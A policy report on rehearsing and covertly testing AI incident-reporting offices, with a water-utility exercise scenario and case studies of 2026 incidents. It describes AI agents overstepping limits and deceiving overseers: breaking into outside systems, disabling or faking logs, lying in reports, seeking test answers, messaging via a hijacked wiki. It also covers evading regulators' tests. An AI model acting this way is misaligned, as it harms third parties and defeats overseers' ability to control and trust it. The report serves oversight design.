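Observers watch without helping. Each has a scoring sheet listing the expected actions and their time limits, and writes down what happened, when, and how they know. Under the US government's Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, evaluators rate each task on a four-step scale, from performed without difficulty to not performed. These ratings are easier to compare than general impressions, but observers should always record the times as well.

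To find out whether a new form or training course helps, organizers also need a comparison group. They could give the same mock report to twelve officials, with six chosen at random to use the new form, and compare how well the two groups understand the report.

The review starts as soon as play ends, while people still remember why they did things. The players give their account first, then the controllers reveal the timetable. The two often differ, because an official who never received a message can't know that it went missing.

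### Talking through a response and carrying it out

A tabletop exercise is good at exposing disagreements. If the developer's lawyer expects the state to call the police, and the state's official expects the developer to, two hours of discussion will probably reveal the problem. It can also show that no plan exists, or that a plan depends on a power nobody has. It is cheap enough to repeat with different people.

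In a tabletop exercise, players describe how things are supposed to work. A player says "I would call the duty officer", and the discussion moves on. In a functional exercise, the player has to find the number and call it, and may reach the voicemail of someone who has left the job. Only a functional exercise can show how long a report waits or whether the form accepts the attachment.

Functional exercises are weakened by the fact that everyone knows about them. Staff read their messages more carefully, and a firm's managers can be candid without consequences because the incident never happened. Failures are therefore more informative than successes. An office that loses a report during an exercise it expected would probably lose a real one, but if it handles the report well, that may only be because staff were being unusually careful. Organizers can reduce this effect by announcing a six-week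 period and keeping the exact weekend secret.

### A Friday night in New York

Suppose New York's new AI office and a large developer agree to rehearse the state's 72-hour reporting duty. In their invented scenario, the developer has told an AI agent to retire some old software on its internal network. The agent finds a forgotten password and uses it to enter a control computer at a water utility that serves 300,000 people. It then switches off its own activity log and reports that it never left the developer's network.

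The break-in alone would not be reportable, since nobody has been hurt. But under the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), the agent's false report may qualify as deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. Access to a large city's water makes it arguable that the risk is catastrophic.

Before the exercise, three independent lawyers read the full facts and decide when the developer would have grounds for a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred. If they disagree, the organizers change the facts until they agree, because otherwise a missed deadline might reflect only a dispute about the law. In this exercise, the lawyers choose 11 a.m. on Saturday.

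| Time | Hours since the duty arose | What the controllers release |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9 p.m. | – | An automatic alert says an agent has logged in to an unknown outside computer. The security team had scheduled a test that night, so the alert may be harmless |
| Friday, 11:30 p.m. | – | The utility emails the developer's public security address about strange log-ins to the computer that controls its pumps |
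| Saturday, 8 a.m. | – | The agent's log has a 40-minute gap. One engineer blames a known software fault, and another suspects the agent |
| Saturday, 11 a.m. | 0 | The second engineer recovers the command that switched off the log, and compares it with the agent's false report |
| Saturday, 3 p.m. | 4 | Outside lawyers advise waiting for a forensic report due on Wednesday |
| Saturday, 6 p.m. | 7 | A contractor at the utility says a chlorine setting changed during the break-in. The utility's manager denies it |
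| Sunday, 4 p.m. | 29 | The utility proves that its staff were running the pumps by hand, so the water was never in danger |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 46 | The state office opens. Its contact for developers is on leave, and the automatic reply names no substitute |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | 72 | The deadline passes. If the developer has not filed, the controllers send the office a prepared report |
| Thursday, 11 a.m. | 120 | The exercise ends, and two specialists interview the official in charge |

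An experienced compliance lawyer plays the outside counsel and earns a bonus for every hour of delay. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) has two triggers, a determination and a reasonable belief, but does not state which applies when they come at different times. The lawyer can argue for the later one, though the more natural reading is that either starts the clock. The lawyer can also point to the software fault, or claim that the exemption for evaluations covers the event because of Friday's scheduled test, although nobody designed that test to provoke deception.

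A well-prepared general counsel can point out that the developer can amend its report later, so it can file on Tuesday without Wednesday's findings. Reporting also doesn't mean accepting blame. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), failing to report is itself a violation, but a large developer can still argue that someone else caused the harm. Observers should write down which arguments the developer's managers accept, because an office that knows the usual excuses can rule them out in its guidance.

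The chlorine dispute tests the separate 24-hour duty to warn an authority of imminent danger. The players learn of the possible danger at 6 p.m. on Saturday and learn 22 hours later that it was a false alarm. Even though the alarm was false, the observers pass the developer only if, during those 22 hours, it warned someone or wrote down a sound reason for not doing so.

The organizers don't need to simulate the contact's absence if they schedule the exercise for a week when that person is on leave. One absence could matter a great deal at such a new office.

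### What to measure

Each link in the reporting chain gets its own measurement and its own pass mark, which the organizers file with an outsider before Friday.

| Link | Measurement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Time from the first alert until someone decides it is not routine | 24 hours |
| Recognize | Time from 11 a.m. on Saturday until a manager accepts that the developer must report | 24 hours |
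| File | Time of filing, and how many of ten key facts the report contains | 72 hours, with eight facts, including the disabled log |
| Receive | Time from filing until a named official opens the report | Same day |
| Understand | Two specialists' separate grades for the official's account of the event | A pass from both |
| Act | A recorded decision with reasons, including whether to tell the attorney general | Thursday, 11 a.m. |

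The office fails the whole exercise if it loses the chlorine warning or doesn't act on it. During the week, the controllers also send the office two reports of harmless events, one about an ordinary software crash and one about a planned security test. If the office escalates both, it is too prone to false alarms.

If the developer never files, the second half of the exercise can still go ahead using the organizers' prepared report on Tuesday. The organizers should keep that result separate from the others, though, because their report will be clearer than anything a reluctant developer would write.

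Passing a single weekend exercise is weak evidence that an office can handle real incidents. An office that would mishandle half of such incidents has a 50% chance of passing one run, but only a 6% chance of passing four in a row. The four runs should involve different developers and events, since staff who have already seen the water utility scenario will recognize it.

### What AI exercises have tested so far

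Nobody has published an exercise like this one for an AI reporting law. The AI exercises that organizers have described were tabletops or simulations, and most were about national crises.

The American government held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with the private sector in June 2024. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for the four-hour exercise. Participants came from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud division and other companies, as well as the FBI, the National Security Agency and other government bodies. They worked through a simulated attack on a system that used AI and discussed what information they would share with one another. A second exercise later that year added companies that use AI in critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial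 Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the participants tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents.

The second exercise came closer to testing an oversight mechanism, because there was a document that could turn out to be wrong. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. But the sharing it describes is voluntary, and the participating companies had chosen to cooperate, so the exercises could not show what a company with something to hide would do. CISA's accounts also give no pass mark or score. The playbook relied on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress let that law lapse for six weeks in the fall of 2025, exposing a weakness that neither exercise was likely to find. CISA also lost about a third of its staff that year, so an exercise from 2024 is weak evidence of what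 the agency can do now.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that the think tank RAND ran four times in 2025. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first hour or so, the players faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The scenario then jumped ahead a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

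The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted faster ways to trace an attack, switches to shut down particular machines, and a response plan, which they believed the government didn't have.

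These ideas are useful, but they are not test results. The scenario withheld the attacker's identity, so players could be expected to ask for better ways to find it. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. One run had nine junior analysts among its 12 players. RAND designed the series to collect ideas from a wide range of people and did not claim to measure the government's performance. Smith and colleagues propose that later runs give players some of the tools that earlier players asked for, or a ready-made playbook to criticize. Organizers could learn whether the tools changed any decisions by assigning them to some groups at random. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the series, covers a biological scenario and also ends with proposed capabilities and playbooks.

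RAND's European branch used the same format with real officials, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior policymakers playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model from a government-backed developer, to launch cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

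These sessions revealed more about real institutions than the American ones did, because many of the gaps also existed outside the game. An official who can't name the threshold for a crisis during an exercise probably can't name it at work. The sessions did not test anyone's procedures, however, because cabinet members made decisions that the players' departments would normally prepare for them.

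The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a shorter simulation at a symposium in Washington on April 8, 2025. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played American agencies and foreign governments, including the CIA, the State Department and China. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a model, then signs of foreign interference. One attendee concluded that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, though a workshop of conference guests could not establish whether this was true. The institute used the event to inform its research on human oversight and presented it as a starting point for thinking about crises.

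Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on October 16, 2026, that the G7 countries would hold exercises to test how the financial system copes with AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) adds that officials have set no date. The ministers' official statement, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, mentions only a discussion of how to strengthen "collective preparedness".

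The G7 can build on the cross-border coordination exercise that its group of cybersecurity experts finished in May, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, wants firms to plan for disruption that hits several of them at once or strikes a technology they share, Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. The new exercises could test institutions if central banks had to reach one another through their real emergency channels while a shared supplier was down, whereas a discussion among ministers would mainly inform the ministers.

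Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning includes red-teaming of worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow. As described, these rehearsals prepare companies for the political aftermath. An oversight body would learn more by asking who was responsible for reporting the incident during the rehearsal and when that person reported it.

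### Practice inspections for arms treaties

Arms control offers better examples of institutions that governments tested before relying on them. While diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, governments held trial inspections at chemical plants in their own countries. They wanted to know which records inspectors would need and whether a company could protect its trade secrets.

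The hardest problem was the challenge inspection, in which one country can demand a search of almost any site in another at short notice. Military officials feared that inspectors looking for nerve gas would see unrelated secrets. Britain practiced such inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s. The hosts learned that they could cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors pick a random selection of rooms, and still show them enough to judge whether the site held chemical weapons. These methods, known as managed access, became part of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

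No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so practice runs are still the main evidence that the procedure would work. They are easier than a real inspection would be, because a government inspecting its own base has no reason to deceive the inspectors. A government with hidden weapons would use managed access to keep inspectors from finding them.

Illinois could borrow the idea before its AI audits begin in 2028. An auditor and a developer could spend a week in 2027 working out which logs the auditor needs and how to examine them without exposing the model's weights. The developer's staff should hide a few known problems to test whether the auditor can find them.

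The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is still not in force, would allow inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometers for signs of a secret underground explosion. In November and December 2014, the organization preparing for the treaty held a full rehearsal in Jordan. More than 200 people took part over five weeks, with about 150 tonnes of equipment. The inspectors used 15 of the 17 permitted search techniques, while other participants played the inspected state and argued with the inspectors over access.

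The organization had held a similar exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and spent the following years fixing the problems it found, so the exercise in Jordan also tested those fixes. The organizers had to simulate the traces of a nuclear explosion, so the exercise was a stronger test of logistics and negotiation than of whether inspectors would detect a real one. AI testers have an advantage because they can copy or alter a developer's logs until the evidence looks just as it would after a real incident.

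### Whether exercises improve performance

Most research on the value of exercises comes from medicine and disaster response. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017) reviewed studies of health exercises and found that participants usually gained knowledge and confidence, but few of the studies followed them into a real emergency. Skryabina and colleagues later surveyed and interviewed health workers who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, and found that those who had taken part in exercises beforehand felt better prepared. But the workers rated their own preparedness, and hospitals may send their keenest staff to exercises.

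The evidence for the review afterward is stronger. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples and found that people who discussed their performance in a structured way did about 20 to 25% better than those who didn't. The gain applies to individuals and teams, mostly on tasks they could repeat. An oversight office faces rarer and more varied events, so its gain may be smaller, but the finding is still a good reason to review the exercise with players before they leave.

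New York could better test whether rehearsal helps by choosing at random which developers rehearse first. If twelve developers agreed, six could go through the Friday-night exercise in the spring, and all twelve could face a different invented incident in the fall. A sample this small could reveal only a large effect. Even if five of the six rehearsed developers filed on time and only two of the other six did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favor of rehearsal about 12% of the time. California and Illinois have nearly the same definition of an incident, so the three states could run the trial together and pool their results.

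## Covert tests and planted cases

A covert test measures what officials do on an ordinary day, without the best behavior that an announced exercise brings out. The testers add a planted case, such as an invented application or report, to the officials' normal work and compare how they handle it with the right answer, which the testers already know.

It helps to run both announced and covert tests. If an office catches 90% of planted reports in an announced exercise but only 60% when nobody expects them, its staff can recognize a serious report, and more training probably won't help much. They may have too many reports to read, or too little reason to read them closely.

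### The procedure

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a team of undercover investigators. *Investigative Operations* (Kutz, 2007) describes how the team runs its tests. Managers first decide whether GAO has the legal authority for the test, whether the agency's own inspector general should do it instead, and whether anyone could get hurt. The investigators then write a plan that covers the legal issues, the controls under test and each step of the deception, and four managers must approve it. The investigators use only information and equipment that anyone can obtain, so the agency can't object that the deception needed an insider.

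During a test outside GAO's headquarters, a second team watches from nearby. If someone uncovers the operation, the second team identifies everyone involved and alerts the police. If the investigators find a weakness that puts the public in immediate danger, they stop and call law enforcement. They document all the evidence, and afterwards they tell the agency about the test and its results and suggest fixes. Their public reports leave out details that would help a criminal.

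When GAO covertly tests an agency, it warns nobody there. A regulator that tests its own staff has to tell someone inside who can stop the test. Two or three officials who don't handle reports would be enough, for example an internal auditor and a lawyer. They should hold a sealed copy of each planted case, along with the correct response and the testers' names.

### Radioactive material for companies that did not exist

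The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies that use radioactive material, such as the moisture gauges found on construction sites, though most states do their own licensing. In February 2007, undercover investigators mailed almost identical applications to the NRC and to one of those states for two fictitious companies. The NRC's examiner phoned to ask for corrections, and the license arrived about four weeks after the application (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007, *Nuclear Security*). The investigators altered the license to remove its limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to ship them machines. The state's examiner said she would visit the company's office before granting a license, so the investigators withdrew that application because the office did not exist.

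Because the applications were so alike, the comparison is more informative than the NRC's failure alone. The state required a visit to every applicant, so its defense didn't depend on an examiner becoming suspicious. The NRC had recently given examiners 12 screening criteria, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip the checks.

The NRC suspended licensing while it decided what to change, and later told its own offices and the states to visit all unknown applicants. For the retest in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three companies and leased an empty space for each. Site visits kept two of them from getting licenses. The official who visited the third accepted the investigators' assurances, and they used the resulting license to arrange purchases that together reached a more dangerous category of material.

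The next team avoided the licensing offices. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators forged licenses, paid two vendors for radioactive material and refused the shipments on delivery. A third order failed because someone recognized the forgery, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners failed to agree on a rule requiring vendors to check such licenses with a regulator, and GAO had recorded no further action as of March 2026.

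The 2016 retest checked whether the fix worked, and the 2022 test checked whether it could be bypassed. An AI office needs both kinds of test, because a firm that can't evade oversight one way will look for another.

### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

GAO has also tested the online marketplaces where Americans buy subsidized health insurance. Its investigators invented applicants, sometimes with Social Security numbers the government had never issued.

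| Coverage year | Fictitious applications | Approved at first |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 12 | 11 |
| 2015 | 10 | 10 |
| 2016 | 15 | 15 |
| 2024 (last two months) | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 | 20 | 19 |

The 2014 count comes from GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2016). Two later reports with the same title cover GAO's 2015 and 2016 rounds. Bagdoyan (2025), in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, gives preliminary results for the last two rows. These rows overlap because the 20 applicants for 2025 include the four from 2024. In 2015, investigators also made eight applications that began as requests for Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, and seven led to some kind of coverage.

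Initial approval is not always a mistake, because the law requires marketplaces to grant coverage while they resolve doubts about an applicant. The marketplaces' later failures are more damaging. In the 2016 round, three applicants sent none of the documents that the marketplaces requested, and only one lost coverage. In late 2024, the federal marketplace announced that it had verified one applicant's income from documents that the investigators had never sent. In September 2025, 18 of that year's 20 applicants still had coverage, costing the government more than $10,000 a month. The marketplace had canceled one policy for lack of proof of citizenship. The investigators had dropped the other application after an insurance broker stopped responding, so the marketplace's checks had definitely caught only one applicant. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) described the investigation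 as still ongoing in July 2026.

Kutz calls the evidence from covert tests "irrefutable", which is fair if the question is whether a weakness exists. But the investigators chose which tricks to try, and GAO warns that the insurance results can't be generalized to all applicants. The tests also included no honest applicants, so they can't show how many a stricter check would turn away.

### Airport screening

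In 2015, auditors from the Department of Homeland Security tried to smuggle banned items through checkpoints at eight American airports. Screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reportedly failed 67 of 70 tests (The Washington Times, 2015). Roth (2015), the inspector general in charge, told Congress that the auditors had no special knowledge or training. The results were also consistent across the eight airports, so a few bad checkpoints are unlikely to explain the failures.

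Another round in 2017 had a failure rate of around 80%, according to an anonymous source quoted in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017). This looks like a modest improvement, but the full results are secret, and outsiders can't tell whether the second round was as hard as the first. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent classified audit, in which investigators questioned whether screening technology could cope with a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on.

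A checkpoint can fail a covert test because the scanner didn't detect the item, the screener didn't follow the procedure, or the procedure was inadequate, as GAO explained in a 2008 review of the TSA's own covert tests. Testers need to record how far the item got and who or what should have caught it, because the failure alone doesn't identify the cause.

The TSA also uses a cheaper kind of planted case. FEDweek describes a technique in which software adds pictures of guns and explosives to X-ray images of real luggage. The software records whether the screener notices them. An agency can plant thousands of these pictures, but they test only the screener, whereas Roth's auditors tested the whole checkpoint. An AI office could similarly add invented reports to an official's reading queue every month, and follow a planted report from filing to decision once or twice a year.

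### How many cases are enough

If an office misses a share *m* of cases, its chance of catching all *n* planted cases is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

An office that misses 9.5% of cases has a 5% chance of catching all 30 in a test. Even after catching all 30, an office could therefore have a miss rate of nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. When an office misses none, dividing three by the number of cases approximates this upper limit.

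| Planted cases | Missed | Likely miss rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | At least 37% |
| 5 | 5 | At least 55% |
| 30 | 0 | At most 9.5% |
| 59 | 0 | At most 5% |
| 299 | 0 | At most 1% |

A few planted cases can expose a bad system, but certifying a good one takes many more. An office that misses 10% of cases would miss two planted cases in a row only 1% of the time, so two misses out of two are strong evidence that an office's miss rate is higher than 10%.

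Requiring a perfect score also fails many good offices. Catching 29 out of 29 planted cases is enough to show a miss rate below 10%, but an office that misses 2% of cases would fail this test 44% of the time. A fairer test would use 61 cases and allow two misses. The same office would then pass 88% of the time, while one that misses 10% would still pass less than 5% of the time.

The arithmetic assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty copies of one trick count for little more than a single case, because a clerk who recognizes the first will probably recognize the rest. The same formula applies to false alarms, so testers who want to show that the false-alarm rate is below 10% also need 29 harmless cases, all handled correctly.

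A small AI office may receive only a few dozen real reports a year. If testers added 61 planted ones, staff would soon suspect every report of being a test. For such an office, covert testing is mainly a way to find failures. Certification would take several years of results, and the early ones would be weak evidence about the current office if its staff or procedures had changed.

### When planted cases don't resemble real ones

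Suppose an office catches 95% of obvious violations and 40% of disguised ones. If 80% of the planted cases are obvious, the office appears to miss 16% of violations. If only 40% of real violations are obvious, it misses 38% of them. Planting more cases in the same proportions would make the 16% estimate more precise without correcting it. Testers should therefore report the miss rate for each type of case and say that the mix of real violations is partly a guess, since nobody has counted the ones that went undetected.

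An invented person or company can also attract suspicion for reasons that wouldn't affect a real cheat. When Kutz's investigators tried to buy surplus military equipment, an official phoned to ask why the buyer had no credit history. They persuaded the official with a fake utility bill. If they had failed, the test might have shown only that the official could spot a buyer invented a few weeks earlier, and a real smuggler with an ordinary bank account would still have got through.

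One way to check whether planted cases look real is to give experienced officials from another agency a mix of real and planted reports and ask them to pick out the fakes. If they do much better than chance, the planted cases need more work.

How often planted cases appear can also affect the results. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. An office that sees a planted emergency every week may therefore perform better than one that sees a real emergency every two years. The frequent practice may be good for the staff, but their test results would overstate how well they'd do without it.

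### Tip-offs and Greyball

In April 2006, a senior TSA official's office sent staff around the country an email headed "Notice of Possible Security Test" that described the testers' methods and appearance, according to Nextgov's *Report concludes internal e-mail compromised airport security test* (2009). Testers had targeted 12 airports. The TSA's head told Congress that the email was a mistake and that nobody had meant to alert screeners. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2009) concluded that TSA officials had compromised the tests. Investigators had separately confirmed tip-offs at the airports in San Francisco and Jackson, Mississippi.

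An agency can make leaks less likely by telling very few people and choosing the dates at random. It can also give each informed official a slightly different false detail, so that a leaked warning reveals its source. A sudden improvement during the test, followed by a return to normal, is another sign that someone talked.

Companies can learn to recognize testers even without a leak. In late 2014, Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission, and city inspectors posed as passengers to catch its drivers. Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify the inspectors, as Mike Isaac revealed in the *New York Times* in March 2017. Employees looked for people who repeatedly opened the app near government offices, checked whether payment cards had links to government or the police, and searched social media. They also looked up the serial numbers of the cheapest phones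 in local shops, because officials often bought those for undercover work. The app then showed the inspectors imaginary cars, or drivers canceled on them.

Portland later found that Uber had tagged 16 officials' accounts and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. Uber said Greyball protected drivers from people who violated its terms of service, but promised to stop using it against regulators. An inspector who couldn't find a car might have concluded that few drivers were breaking the rules, so the tool could make the company look more law-abiding as well as help it avoid fines.

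An AI developer could do the same to officials who pose as ordinary customers, since it sees their accounts, payment details and every question they ask. Officials can make this harder by testing through many real people's accounts, with the owners' permission, and mixing test questions with everyday ones. They can also repeat the requests from an openly official account. If the official account gets safer answers, the developer may be treating known testers differently.

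### Sending false reports to an AI regulator

A covert test of New York's AI office would involve filing a report that the testers know to be false. New York makes it a crime to knowingly file a false document with a public office, and a separate crime to report an invented emergency that is likely to cause alarm. Researchers or journalists should not try this on their own. The office's parent department could authorize a test in writing, with prosecutors' agreement. A more independent organizer would be the state comptroller, whose auditors have already tested how New York City handles complaints about hiring software.

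A test with an invented company would be hard to repeat here. When Kutz and colleagues ran theirs, there were about 22,000 licenses for radioactive material in the United States, so one more small builder attracted no attention. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, and the office's staff will know their names. The testers would need a real developer to file the planted report, and their legal permission would have to cover the developer too. They could instead use the channel for reports from the public, but the office has more freedom to set those aside, so this would test a different duty.

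A false report can also waste other people's time. If the office believed that an AI agent had tampered with a city's water, it might call the police, the utility and the health department. One of the officials who know about the test should be able to stop such a call before it goes out and record what the staff were about to do. If nobody can guarantee that, the testers should rehearse the emergency openly. They should also limit the staff hours that planted cases take up and cancel the test if a serious real report arrives.

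A greater danger is that officials start to dismiss real reports as tests. The office needs a firm rule that staff treat every report as genuine until an official who knows which reports are tests tells them otherwise. Nobody should be able to close a file just because they suspect it is a test.

Entrapment becomes an issue if testers tempt a company to break the law, for instance by having a fake customer ask it to keep an incident quiet. In American criminal law, defendants can claim entrapment if the government induced them to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. In 1992, the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a Nebraska farmer who had ordered illegal pornography after government agents sent him mail from invented organizations for more than two years. Fines for failing to report an AI incident are civil, so this defense may not apply directly, but a company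 would still complain of unfair treatment. Testers can offer an ordinary opportunity to cheat and record the response, without pressing the company or raising the reward after it refuses.

Officials who mishandle a planted report may fear for their jobs, which gives staff a reason to warn one another about tests. The office should promise in advance not to discipline anyone for a single miss, leave names out of the results, and debrief the staff involved soon after the test.

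## Testing incident reporting

An office can handle every planted report correctly and still never hear about a serious incident if the law doesn't require the company to report it. The simplest way to look for this failure is to write down what happened in a known event and check it against each element of the legal definition of a reportable incident, to see whether the company would have had to tell anyone. Testers can do this without permission or cooperation from the office.

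### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack. It switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to an isolated computing environment, whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test and broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods.

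Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. The public first heard about the breach from Hugging Face, the victim, which announced it on July 16. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own agents were responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated within limits that OpenAI set. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported.

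On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused none of these. Legislators chose this deliberately, as the bill's late amendments limited some categories to actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis.

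The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer, and it is less obvious whether the incident qualifies. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) considers each element of the category separately. One is that the model must have used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena left this open because when they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. METR's finding about the faked logs makes it much easier to answer yes.

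The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met.

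Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision and a model evading its developer's control. The agents did both, but the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or of damage above a billion dollars. Arnold and Llerena call this element the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in did little damage and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat. The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, though a lawyer could argue against it.

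Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often can't tell whether an event involved deception or raised catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it, even though the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. A replay should reproduce this difficulty. Testers can give one group of lawyers only what the company knew on the first day and another group the full facts. If only the second group finds a duty to report, the threshold depends on information the company gets too late.

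Testers can use the same replay to compare laws. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the earlier bill the governor vetoed, would have covered the break-in. Lawyers who don't know which text became law could apply the vetoed bill and the enacted law to the same facts.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, although it may not have had to. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, explain that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out the break-in, because nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face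 Incident*, adds that the requirement may also not have applied because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and began looking into the incident. Someone had evidently read the report and compared it with what the office needed. No one has shown that the American offices have done the same.

It is harder to assess whether companies report on time. OpenAI also filed a European report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to pass messages to one another. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not give its date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long OpenAI took to report. Even with the date, they would have to decide for themselves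 what counts as undue delay, because the Act sets no number of days.

### The Medicare portal and the visa forms

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI had known about the breach for a month before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized, admitting that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

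The visa forms were a milder case. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

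| Event | Rule | Duty to report | Delay | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | SB 53 | None, according to the state, though the wording is arguable | OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face, July | EU AI Act | Doubtful, but OpenAI reported | No fixed deadline | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal, June | SB 53 | Probably none | About three months, including one after OpenAI knew | OpenAI |
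| Visa forms, May and August | SB 53 | None | Up to five months before public disclosure | Anthropic |

California's threshold clearly captured none of the three events. It could still capture other serious incidents, since these are only events that came to light and that somebody chose because they were interesting. The visa-form incident may not be a matter for a state emergency office. Before a replay, a panel of specialists should decide, without looking at the legal definition, which events the authorities needed to hear about. The list should also include dull events, such as an agent crashing its own test machine, so that testers can see how many harmless events a threshold would capture.

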